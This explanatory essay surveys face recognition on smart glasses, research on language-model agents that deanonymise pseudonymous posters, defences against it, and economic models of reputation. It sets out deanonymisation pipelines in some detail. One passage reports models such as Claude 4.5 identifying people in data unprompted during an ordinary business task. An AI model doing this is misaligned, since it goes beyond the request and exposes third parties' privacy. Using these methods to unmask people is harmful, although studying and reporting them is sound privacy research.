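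The demonstration showed that the chain could work, but not how often. Precision and recall can't be calculated from a video of successes. The students also worked in and around Boston and Harvard, where unusually many passengers probably have a staff page or a press article with a photograph.

Nguyen told 404 Media that the aim was to raise awareness and that the pair would not release their code. But the idea spread anyway, and within a month PimEyes received 53 requests to connect other software to its search engine, compared with seven in the whole of the previous year. Gobronidze said his worst fears had come true. By late 2025 the company had used search patterns to identify and block more than 150 accounts that broke its terms, but Gobronidze conceded that no platform can fully prevent misuse.

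### How many people wear the glasses?

Camera glasses were still rare when the students ran their experiment. UploadVR reported in 2025 that Ray-Ban Meta glasses had sold two million units and that the makers planned to have the capacity to produce 10 million a year by the end of 2026. EssilorLuxottica, which makes the glasses with Meta, sold more than seven million pairs in 2025 alone. Cheaper models cost about $250.

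Growth seems to have slowed since. EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) reports the company's growth in wearables revenue for the third quarter of 2026, but that category includes its Nuance Audio hearing glasses, so camera glasses alone could have grown faster or slower. KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* also mentions signs that growth in smart glasses is slowing.

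Seven million pairs would be about one for every fifty people in the United States, although many belong to people elsewhere. If one passenger in fifty wore a pair, a carriage of forty would contain at least one wearer slightly more than half the time. Other companies are also entering the market. Google's glasses have a recording light and a feature that redacts faces, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*.

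None of these sales figures measures the use of face recognition. The glasses that Meta and Google sell do not identify passers-by, and a wearer who wanted that would have to do as the Harvard students did. A manufacturer could change this by adding the feature itself, and Meta has come close to doing so.

### NameTag

Meta used face recognition to tag people in Facebook photographs until 2021, when it shut the system down over privacy concerns. In 2024 it brought the technology back to detect faces in scam advertisements. It also considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses, but reportedly dropped the idea because of technical problems and ethical worries.

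In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to add facial recognition to its smart glasses. According to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*, the feature, known inside the company as Name Tag, would let wearers identify people and get information about them from Meta's assistant. An internal document from May 2025 set out a plan to offer it first to people attending a conference for the blind, which Meta did not do, and then to the public. In the document, staff wrote that they wanted to launch during a "dynamic political environment", when they expected critics in civil society to be busy with other things.

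Meta was still deciding whom the glasses should recognise. One option was people the wearer already knew through a Meta platform, and another was people the wearer might not know but who had a public account on a site such as Instagram. The sources ruled out a tool that could look up anyone. The first option is contacts-only recognition, but for a bystander the second would come close to open-web face search, with the same problem of lookalikes, unless Meta narrowed the gallery by location or mutual friends.

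On 4 June 2026 the magazine *WIRED* reported that much of the system was already on people's phones. Its reporters had examined the Meta AI app, which pairs the glasses with a phone and has more than 50 million downloads. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that Meta had added core components as early as January. Three AI models followed the steps described above: one found faces, one cropped them, and one turned them into templates to compare with those stored on the phone. If Meta had switched the feature on, the wearer would apparently have received an alert when the glasses recognised someone. Meta renamed the feature "Connections" in a May version of the app, which invited users to "remember the people you met".

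A security researcher who reviewed the code found that no part of it was running or sending biometric data to Meta, according to Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* (2026). Staff at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, confirmed *WIRED*'s findings by studying the program's code without running it (static analysis).

PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) reports that the system would have cropped and indexed any face it failed to recognise, then stored it on the phone for later processing. In the terms used here, the system would have remembered people before it identified them, so the phone would have held more than the wearer's contacts. If the man on the train had used it, his phone could have kept the woman's face without a name, and he could have added her name if he ever learned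 it.

EFF described code that could identify strangers in public, whereas Engadget's *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) suggested the code might have been meant to help users recognise people they had already met. The reported design fits Engadget's reading better, because software that compares faces only with a gallery on the phone cannot name anyone not in it. But Meta could have changed that by filling the gallery from its own accounts, which was one of the options in the February report.

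On 5 June, the day after the report, Meta released an update that removed the code. It denied that the timing was related to the report, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. Ryan Daniels, a spokesperson, said that the code was only evidence that the company was exploring such features, that nothing had shipped to consumers, and that "we are not building a central face database". That last statement does not rule out a system that keeps a separate gallery on each user's phone. Andy Stone, the vice president of communications, called the feature purely exploratory. According to EFF, Meta would not tell *WIRED* whether it planned to bring NameTag back or what it had done with any data from internal testing.

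In July, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was still considering face recognition for its AI glasses (Hutchinson 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). He said that the most common request from blind users was to know who was in the room, meaning people they already knew, and that veterans with brain injuries had asked for help remembering whom they were talking to and how they knew them. In August, the US patent office published a Meta patent on glasses that identify people by their faces and edit the wearer's evening into a highlight reel (Cox 2026, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*). The patent is weaker evidence of a plan than Bosworth's remarks, because companies patent many things they never sell.

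At its annual conference in September, Meta presented updates to its glasses, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called Muse, an agent that carries out tasks for its user, the "centerpiece" of the company's hopeful outlook for AI (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent*). As of early December 2026, Meta had announced no launch date for face recognition on its glasses, and its latest known statement on the subject was Bosworth's remarks in July. The requests he described are good reasons for contacts-only recognition, and neither group asked the glasses to keep the faces of people they had never met.

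## How can an assistant work out who someone is from what they write and post?

A name found from someone's face leads only to what they have published under that name, and people write a good deal online under pseudonyms. Suppose the woman on the train posts under an invented username in a forum for hospital staff, where she has described her ward, a manager she cannot stand, and a miscarriage that her colleagues don't know about. Deanonymisation means linking an account or text like this to the person behind it. The man in the glasses could use her name to look for the account, and the manager could come across the account and try to work out who writes it.

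### Before language models

Researchers first worked out people's identities from tables of data. Around 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, date of birth and sex together single out about 87 per cent of people in the United States. There are about 58,000 combinations of birth date and sex over eighty years, and an American postcode seldom covers more than a few tens of thousands of people, so most residents share their combination with no one else in their postcode. Anyone who has a list of names with those three details can put names to medical records that also contain them.

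Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov similarly used film ratings to match some Netflix subscribers to people who had rated films on the public site IMDb. Netflix had published its subscribers' ratings, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. The researchers' method gave more weight to obscure films than to popular ones, and it offered a match only if the best candidate scored well above the next.

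Both methods need data in matching columns, which forum posts don't have. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that language models could supply this data by inferring a writer's location, occupation or income from ordinary comments. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that suggests the writer lives in Melbourne. The models inferred these details without finding the writers' names.

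### From a profile to a name

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, added the missing step. Their system works in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model reads everything an account has posted and lists the traits that are distinctive and likely to last. In the paper's invented example, a paediatric nurse in a small Canadian town keeps pythons, brews mead and serves as a volunteer firefighter.
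2. **Search.** Software turns the list into a string of numbers, much as face-recognition software does with a face, and retrieves the most similar profiles from a pool of candidates.
3. **Reason.** A model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest person, or nobody. In some tests a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The system scores how sure it is of each match and discards those below a threshold.

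To measure this, the researchers needed pseudonymous accounts whose owners they already knew. They found people who had openly linked two of their accounts, then removed the link, along with names, web addresses and usernames. They also split one person's posting history in half and tested whether the system could match the halves.

The most direct test used an agent that searched the web and chose its own follow-up searches. It tried to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, from an edited summary of each person's posts. All of them had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their profiles. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and named nobody for the rest. It therefore identified 67 per cent of the users, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The agent did less well on Reddit, where it identified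 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice. Many of the career posts never mentioned an employer or a project.

It is hard to tell how much of an agent's success comes from the search engine, so the team also ran the four stages on fixed pools of candidates. They compared the results with those of an adapted version of the Netflix method.

| Test | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Netflix method at 99% precision |
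|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| From one Reddit film forum to others | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| From a Reddit user's earlier comments to later ones | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The LinkedIn test is closest to the case of the man in the glasses, because it starts with a known person and looks for their pseudonymous account. Most of its success came from the reasoning stage, since similarity search alone reached only 4.4 per cent recall at 99 per cent precision. The 45.1 per cent figure may be a little high, as the paper's analysis of pool size gives 33.0 per cent for what appears to be the same test.

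The film test was hard because the system saw only opinions about films, and nearly half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90 per cent precision, it identified 3.1 per cent of those users, but 48.1 per cent of people who had discussed at least ten of the same films in both.

### Bigger crowds and missing people

A larger pool contains more lookalikes, as it does in face search, but here recall falls surprisingly slowly. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90 per cent precision fell from 68.3 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55.2 per cent with 89,000. Recall fell by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, the system would still find 45 per cent of people among a million candidates and 27 per cent among 100 million, though nobody has tested it on pools of that size.

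The tests in the table also assume that the person is somewhere in the pool. A real searcher often can't know that, and will sometimes put a name to somebody who isn't there. Lermen and colleagues express the effect as a formula:

Precision = πT ÷ (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who are in the pool. Among those people, T is the share the system matches correctly and W is the share it matches to someone else. F is the share of targets outside the pool for whom it still offers a match. Suppose T is 50 per cent and W and F are both 5 per cent. Precision, the share of offered matches that are correct, is then 91 per cent if every target is in the pool, 50 per cent if one in ten is, and 9 per cent if one in a hundred is.

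A searcher can reduce false identifications by accepting only the surest matches. Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system could find about 9 per cent of those matches while keeping 90 per cent of its answers correct. By their own formula, this requires the system to give a false match to no more than about one in a million people who have no match. The experiment included only 5,000 such people, too few to measure so low a rate, so the figure should be treated with caution.

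### Were the test subjects easy to find?

The Hacker News users were probably much easier to find than people who want to stay hidden. Somebody who links a LinkedIn page to an account has little reason to be careful about what they post there. Removing the link still leaves mentions of employers, towns and hobbies that a careful writer would have left out. Two halves of one Reddit history are also more alike than a person's official and secret accounts.

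The researchers accept that their recall may be too high for this reason. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to the real world, because a well-calibrated system should not err more often on careful people. Even if that is right, precision could still be lower. If the agent had correctly identified only 20 of the 338 people and still made 25 mistakes, more than half the names it gave would have been wrong.

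In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published 1,250 interviews in which an AI had asked professionals about their use of AI at work. The interviewees had not announced their identity, and the company had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists, found 24 that mentioned published work, and matched six to particular publications. Some were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

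Lermen's team later identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection and judged two further names wrong. They had to check the matches by hand because the data had no answer key. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched for all 1,250 interviewees and identified 43 of them (3.4 per cent) consistently over repeated runs. That rate is far below the Hacker News figure, and they had only one conversation per person to work from.

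The interviewees still had something to lose, because some had admitted doubts about their technical skills or criticised colleagues, and others had described uses of AI that their employers or journals might forbid. The script for the general workforce included an assurance that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed to you". Li told Anthropic about the matches within a day of the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to publication and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

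To test models against known answers, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had talked about themselves on Reddit. The best models identified 47 to 48 per cent of these people. When the right person appeared in the search results, the models named them in 91 per cent of cases, so the main obstacle was finding a page about them. Average recall across the models was 51 per cent for professors and only 6 per cent for actors. A professor's page lists an institution, a research topic and publications that together fit one person, whereas many actors share the same credits. A hospital worker listed on a staff page is probably easier to identify than an actor but harder than a professor.

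### A cheaper investigator

A skilled investigator could read the same posts and follow the same clues as the system Lermen and colleagues built, and they don't claim that it notices things a person would miss. But the investigator would need hours, so people saved that effort for important targets. On this account, identifying someone has become cheaper, which has reduced the practical obscurity that protected everyone else. The stalkers who bought addresses from data brokers already had their target's name, whereas an agent can now find the names of at least some people for a few dollars.

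Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give independent support for this in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They reran the Netflix problem with general-purpose agents that had plain instructions and no purpose-built matching method. Given only two slightly inaccurate ratings per person, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right subscriber out of 1,000 in 79.2 per cent of cases. The original method was right in 56 to 60 per cent, depending on how much leeway it allowed on dates, and Claude 4.5 did no better than that, at 53.3 per cent. With eight ratings, every method was right at least 97 per cent of the time, so GPT-5's advantage showed when there was little data. An ordinary person can now use such an agent without knowing any statistics.

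Ko's team also found that agents sometimes identify people when nobody has asked them to. They gave models two small tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without, that had exactly one person in common. The user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 14 to 16 of every 20 cases, and GPT-5 in five or fewer. An assistant asked only to summarise a local forum might likewise tell the user who one of its members is.

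### Recognising a writer from one text

People can also be identified by how they write. Stylometry measures style through features such as sentence length, punctuation and range of vocabulary. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, gave such measurements to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and tested it on news articles. With one suspect and 500 of that person's earlier articles, it scored 0.83 on a scale that combines precision and recall, where guessing would score about 0.5. With ten suspects it scored 0.36. With no suspects, its first guess was right for 7.8 per cent of articles if the researchers had stocked a database of authors in advance, and never right if they had not. A tool like this would help a manager who already suspected one nurse, but it could do little for someone with neither a suspect nor a database of authors.

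Newer models have changed that for people who publish a lot. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished draft into Claude Opus 4.7, which named her as the most likely author. It also recognised a school progress report she had written and her college application essay from 15 years earlier, she writes in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument). When Piper tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names, Claude could not identify them but guessed other members of the same circle, including Piper. In *Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026), a blogger who calls himself one of the internet's most minor personalities repeated the test and was also recognised.

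In late 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave AI models one text at a time and asked who wrote it, with no web search, list of suspects or samples of anyone's writing (*Frontier models need only one text*). The best evidence comes from 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor who wrote each one had ever been public, so no model could have learned the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of them. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, its accuracy rose to 76 per cent when it was given the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers. A staff directory would presumably help a manager identify an anonymous employee in the same way.

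Fable 5.2 also identified the username behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments. Getting from a username to a person's legal name would take a second step, which is roughly what Lermen's agent did.

Fable 5.2 identified people much more often when it had probably seen more of their writing in training. It identified the author of 69 per cent of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in a forum over the previous year, but only 2 per cent of comments by users with no recent activity there. It also did worse on short texts, recognising who wrote only 14 per cent of stories under 500 words.

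The averages understate the risk to well-known writers, because Fable 5.2's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. On public texts, it was right 87 per cent of the time when its stated confidence was 25 per cent or more. Someone could run it on a thousand comments and keep only the confident answers. These results also weaken the argument that assistants only reduce the effort of identifying people, since few human investigators could name a stranger from a single anonymous review without looking anything up.

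A match in style is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a model that recognises a writer can sometimes imitate them. Desai's team had Claude Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, then asked it who had written them. For accounts it knew well and had already recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one of two fakes to the user in 45 per cent of cases. Someone who wanted to get the nurse into trouble could try using a model to imitate the nurse's writing.

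### Photographs

People who write little may still post pictures, and a picture can reveal where they were. Software can estimate the location from details such as road markings, vegetation, utility poles and the lettering on signs. In 2023 a group of Stanford students trained a model called PIGEON on Google Street View images. About 40 per cent of its guesses were within 25 kilometres of the right spot, and it won all six of its matches against a leading professional player of GeoGuessr, a location-guessing game. By 2025 people were using ordinary chatbots to locate their own snapshots.

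One location rarely identifies a person, but several together can do so nearly as well as a name. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Four dated holiday pictures on an unnamed account could be just as distinctive. To find the owner's name, a searcher would still need another source that puts a named person in the same places, such as a friend's tagged photographs.

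### What writers can do about it

Rewriting a text with AI hides its style fairly well but its content badly. When Zhang and Zhang had a model paraphrase news articles, the share of articles whose true author was among the top three guesses fell from 15.6 to 3.5 per cent. When the text was compared with a single known suspect, the score fell only from 0.83 to 0.76, but it fell to 0.56, not far above chance, when the rewriting followed advice on which habits had identified the author. In Desai's tests, paraphrasing cut Opus 5.5's accuracy at identifying authors from 16.8 to 10.4 per cent on Reddit comments, and from about 41 to 15 per cent on a smaller set of private reviews.

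*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) found less benefit, reporting that several rewriting tools had a negligible effect on whether an AI company could work out who had written the prompts it received. This may be because most such tools treat each text separately, as *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) points out, while a searcher can combine everything an account has posted. A rewritten post still contains the details a searcher can combine, such as a ward, a town and a pet python.

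Wen and Li compared ways of removing such facts, using 143 of their artificial interviews. Before any editing, 12 model set-ups identified the speaker in 75 per cent of cases on average. Software that masks names and places lowered this only to 62 per cent. Blacking out the phrases that a model trained on past searches had marked as risky lowered it to 35 per cent. Replacing true details with plausible false ones did about as well, at 34 per cent, while changing less than 1 per cent of the characters. However, in 99 of the 143 interviews at least one model still identified the speaker, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. In a forum where people ask for advice, false details will also lead to answers that don't fit the asker's life.

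Posting less should help, since recall rose sharply with the number of shared films and the number of Reddit posts. Using separate accounts for separate subjects might help for the same reason, though none of these studies tested it, and it would mean giving up a familiar name and the friends who know it. Deleting old posts helps less, because it does not remove them from models already trained on them.

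Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms could limit how quickly anyone can download posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports, but they did not measure how well this would work. Such limits would be most useful against someone comparing a name with 89,000 accounts, but would hardly slow down someone who reads one account's posts and asks an assistant who wrote them.

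## Would strangers behave better if everyone could be recognised and remembered?

Software that can identify a nurse from her forum posts could also identify a man who shouts at her on a station platform. For now, nobody he meets tomorrow will know what he did. If they could all find out, he would have a reason not to shout, and honest people would find it easier to trust a stranger with a parcel, a spare room or a lift home. Economists and biologists have worked out that whether this kind of reputation keeps people honest depends mainly on how many people can see it and how often it is accurate.

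### Keeping strangers honest

Two people who meet every day can keep each other honest, because either can stop helping the other. Passengers on a train mostly can't, since somebody who cheats one passenger will probably deal with a different one next time. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can still restrain cheats if cheating one person brings sanctions from others. This can work even when people know only what has happened to them personally. Anyone who is cheated starts cheating others, and the cheating spreads until it reaches the person who started it. Somebody who foresees this, and cares enough about future dealings, won't cheat in the first place.

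Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that "contagious" punishments, in which people who are cheated start cheating others, can sustain cooperation in a large population whose members cannot recognise one another. People need not be unusually patient, and a little noise does not ruin the cooperation. This counts against the view that strangers must know each other's names to behave well. But a thief in a city of millions would hardly expect to be punished in this way for stealing one wallet, and most of the punishment would fall on people who had done nothing wrong.

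Small groups can do better because, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain in *Sustaining Cooperation*, their members can see who misbehaved and exclude that person. Kandori's other main result shows how a large group could do the same. As the blogger yyasuda (2005) summarises it, a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if everyone carries a label that changes with their conduct according to fixed rules. People can then avoid cheats and go on trusting everyone else. The label has to stay with the person, but it doesn't have to be a legal name.

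### When does helping pay?

In 1998 the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled people who help those with a good record. *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020) describes how each person's "image score" in their model rises by a point when they help someone and falls by a point when they do not.

Suppose a man's card fails at the ticket barrier and the passenger behind him could pay his fare. Paying would cost the passenger c and be worth b to the man, where b is larger than c because he would otherwise miss his train. Let q be the chance that the next person who could help you knows your record. Suppose also that nearly everyone helps unless they know the other person refuses to help, and that everyone has one chance to help and needs help once.

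A helper pays c and receives b, so ends up with b − c. A refuser pays nothing but gets help only from people who don't know the record, which is worth (1 − q)b on average. Helping pays when b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to:

qb > c

Suppose being helped is worth 4 points (b) and helping someone takes 1 point (c). Helping is then the better policy only if the chance that someone knows your record (q) exceeds 0.25. If one person in ten knows it, a refuser gets 3.6 points and a helper gets 3. If half of people know it, the refuser gets only 2. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) notes that this condition, q > c/b, has the same form as Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals help their relatives, with q in place of kinship.

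This is the best argument for letting strangers look each other up. The chance that a stranger knows your record, q, is close to 1 in a village and close to 0 in a big city. Face search could raise q in cities, and on these figures it would be enough if slightly more than one stranger in four knew your record. People who already behave well but cannot prove it to strangers would gain most.

The condition shows that helping can survive once it is common, but not that it will become common. Where almost everyone refuses to help, a helper sometimes fails to recognise a refuser, helps them and gets nothing back.

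### Wrong records and missing reasons

The calculation assumes that every record is right. To illustrate what mistakes would do, suppose that a known record is wrong with probability e, so that a helper looks like a refuser or a refuser like a helper. (This extension is a simple illustration, and it ignores the small saving helpers make when they wrongly turn somebody away.) A helper now gets help with probability 1 − qe, and a refuser with probability 1 − q + qe. The difference between them is q(1 − 2e), so helping pays when:

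q(1 − 2e)b > c

With b at 4 and c at 1, an error rate of 10 per cent raises the threshold for q from 0.25 to about 0.31. An error rate of 25 per cent raises it to 0.5, and at 37.5 per cent or more helping isn't worthwhile even if everyone looks up everyone. The formula fits a more general result in *A mechanism of Individualistic Indirect Reciprocity with internal and external dynamics* (2021), which is that reputation can sustain helping only if the gap between a reputable and a disreputable person's chances of getting help exceeds the cost of helping divided by its benefit.

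The illustration makes face search look better than it should in one respect, because everybody in it faces a fresh risk of error at each meeting. In reality, a false match or a malicious web page can follow the same person from one meeting to the next. If everyone who looks up a woman finds someone else's conviction for theft, she will get help only from people who don't look, however she behaves, so her reputation gives her no reason to be honest.

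An accurate record can also mislead. Suppose the woman on the train refuses to pay a man's fare because she has just seen him threaten the guard. Under image scoring she loses a point, just as she would for refusing a blameless person. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) explains that image scoring cannot distinguish justified punishment from exploitation because it is based only on what the donor did. Under the rival "standing" rule, refusing to help somebody with a bad record does not harm your reputation. Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd found that image scoring is not stable once people make mistakes, whereas the standing rule can be. But the standing rule requires an observer to know the man's record as well as the woman's refusal, and a ten-second clip of her turning away from him would leave out his record.

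### What the recorders keep

By 2025 several companies were selling wearable devices that record their owners' conversations. Bee, a wristband costing about $50, listened unless the wearer muted it and turned speech into text and summaries. Its maker, which Amazon agreed to buy that July, said it did not keep the audio. The Limitless pendant kept recordings as well as transcripts, so its owner could play a conversation back. Meta bought the company in December 2025 and ended sales of the pendant. In August 2025 Nguyen and Ardayfio, the students who built I-XRAY, announced glasses that would transcribe every conversation and had no light to warn other people. From April 2025 ChatGPT could also draw on a user's past conversations, so a complaint about a neighbour could affect its advice months later.

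Most of these products store what people say, and a stranger appears as an unnamed voice unless somebody says their name or the owner adds it. Meta's unreleased NameTag system would have gone further by storing the faces of people it did not recognise.

None of this raises q much on its own, because q is the chance that the next person you meet knows your record. If the man in the glasses logs an argument with the woman on the train, only he can search the log. He may treat her differently next time, but the forty other passengers learn nothing from it. Her reputation changes only if he posts the log, or if an app pools many users' logs. Others would then rely on one side's account, transcribed by software on a noisy train, so e would probably rise along with q.

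Long memories also make it harder to recover from a mistake. In *Delete* (2009), the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued that for most of history people forgot by default and remembering took effort, and that digital storage has reversed this. He describes Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist whom American border guards turned away in 2006 after one of them searched for his name online and found an article in which he mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s. Mayer-Schönberger proposed that people should set expiry dates on the information they store.

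Reputation models give some support for letting records of bad behaviour expire. Under image scoring, people who have refused help can win back the lost points by helping others, so they always have a reason to start behaving well. If others keep refusing someone because of a lapse forty years ago, that person gains nothing from good conduct. But a woman deciding whether to go home with a man she has just met may have good reason to care about an old conviction for assault, so a single expiry date for all records would serve her badly.

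### If everyone could look

The physicist and novelist David Brin argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that cameras would spread regardless of the law, and that the important question was who could see the pictures. He imagined two cities full of cameras, one where only the police see the pictures and one where any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin thought that secrecy rules mostly help the powerful, who can get round them, and that ordinary people are safer when they can watch back. He compared this to a restaurant, where diners could stare at each other or listen in but seldom do, because others would catch them.

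Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, replied in 2008 that equal access to information does not make people equal. A police officer who knows your name can arrest you, but knowing the officer's name doesn't let you arrest them. A patient who undresses for a doctor would gain nothing if the doctor undressed too.

Brin's argument works better between two passengers than between a citizen and the police, since neither passenger has any official power. But the two may have very different things to fear. If a woman has moved house to get away from a former partner, finding his new address does not make up for his finding hers. The restaurant comparison also depends on people being able to see the intrusion, and passengers on a train can see a man staring but cannot see him running a search. Brin's kind of restraint would require the woman to learn that the man had looked her up.

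### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tested a version of this argument nationwide. Around 2005, anonymous users exposed several people's identities online and attacked them viciously, and politicians blamed anonymity. From July 2007, the largest websites had to verify users' identities before letting them post, and by 2009 the rule covered 153 sites. Most sites still let people post under pseudonyms, but the authorities could trace the author of an illegal post.

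Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, counted swear words in posts on two political forums. On a large portal where people used nicknames, the share of posts with swear words fell from 5.16 per cent in the 60 days before the rule to 3.71 per cent in the 60 days after. Over the same weeks of 2006, before the rule existed, it had risen from 5.95 to 6.68 per cent. On a newspaper forum that already displayed real names, the share barely changed, from 4.66 to 4.71 per cent.

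These figures suggest that the rule worked, but other results from the same study are less clear. Of 199 portal users who had sworn in the month before the rule, 32 per cent swore again in the month after it, compared with 30 per cent of a similar group in 2006. So the forum may have become politer mainly because different people were posting, or because the same people changed how much they posted. The regulator's own study found that malicious comments had fallen by only 0.9 per cent, according to Poynter (2012).

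The best comparison comes from the election campaign of April 2012, when the rule was about to expire and some news sites had already stopped checking identities. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) analysed 13,219 comments on 26 of these sites.

| Comments written | Share that were abusive |
|---|---|
| On sites that still checked identities | 18.1% |
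| On sites that did not | 11.5% |
| Through a linked social-media account | 10.7% |
| Without one | 17.0% |

Nobody assigned sites or commenters to these groups at random. Sites with the worst commenters may have been the most likely to keep the identity checks, and people who link their own profile to a comment may be calmer to begin with. The table is still relevant to face search because it separates two kinds of identification. Identity checks let the authorities trace commenters, while a linked profile let other readers see who they were. Only the linked profile was associated with less abuse, which is some evidence that people care what their peers think of them. The association was absent among the great majority of commenters, who wrote three comments or fewer. About 13 per cent of their comments were abusive with or without a profile.

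The Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012, noting that the regulator's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts and that Korean users were moving to foreign sites the rule did not cover. It also objected to sites storing users' identities. A year earlier, hackers had stolen the details of about 35 million users of the sites Nate and Cyworld, as Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011) reported. In a later case the court upheld identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, but only by five votes to four, according to Choi in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

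A later Korean experiment comes closer to the labels in Kandori's model. In March 2020 Naver, the country's largest portal, let readers click on a commenter's nickname and see everything that person had posted under news stories. By the company's own figures, reported in Asia Economy's *Negative Comments Violating Naver Regulations Decreased by 63%*, the total number of comments fell by only 0.7 per cent. Kim, Han and Jiang (2023), in *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors*, also found fewer malicious comments, but regarded the overall drop in comments as a side effect of the policy. The change shows that a visible history can influence people without revealing their legal names to other readers. If the record makes people behave, the case for reputation does not require anyone to identify the woman on the train.

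### Abuse under real names

Reputation restrains people only if they expect their behaviour to harm them. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) examined all 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on a German website between 2010 and 2013. Everyone who signed gave the site a name and address, then chose whether to show the name publicly. About a fifth of the comments contained at least one term from a list of 1,481 insults, swear words and expressions of disgust. People who showed their names were slightly more aggressive than those who hid them, even among comments on the same petition. The gap was widest on petitions about a public scandal.

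Rost and colleagues think that people who attack a politician or a company often believe they are defending a moral rule, so they see no reason to feel ashamed, and a real name gives their anger more weight with people who agree. The link between real names and aggression was small, and the study cannot show that displaying a name makes anyone more aggressive. Only 4 per cent of the petitions targeted an individual, so the findings may not apply to a quarrel between two passengers. But the results are evidence against the idea that abuse mostly comes from anonymous people.

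An audience can also make people behave worse. Goto and Tsuru (2025), in *Social Approval Seeking and Misperceived Legitimization*, studied a large Japanese question-and-answer site that began to show how many tokens of thanks each user and post had received. They treated users with public social-media profiles as approval-seekers and compared them with other users. The approval-seekers' answers became more toxic by 0.22 standard deviations, and the gap grew to 0.49 when users could exchange tokens for coupons. Some of them had apparently seen well-liked toxic posts on the front page and assumed that the whole community approved. They were mistaken, and lost more likes from everyone else than they gained from other toxic users. However, users who gave details such as their employer or job title did not become more toxic.

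### Pictures of eyes

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the question by testing whether people behave better near pictures of eyes. In the best-known experiment, Melissa Bateson and colleagues hung pictures above an honesty box in a university tea room, and people paid more for their drinks when the pictures showed eyes than when they showed flowers. Researchers also reported that pictures of eyes reduced littering and bicycle theft.

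Later tests were less consistent. *No effect of 'watching eyes'* reports an experiment in which 355 people decided how much money to share with someone else. Images of eyes made no difference, and neither did making the choices public, although people in the public condition felt more observed. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* reports a similar lack of effect on gifts to charity. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, help to explain the mixed results. Stephanie Northover and colleagues (2017) found that eyes did not make people more generous, but Keith Dear and colleagues (2019) found that they cut antisocial behaviour by about a third.

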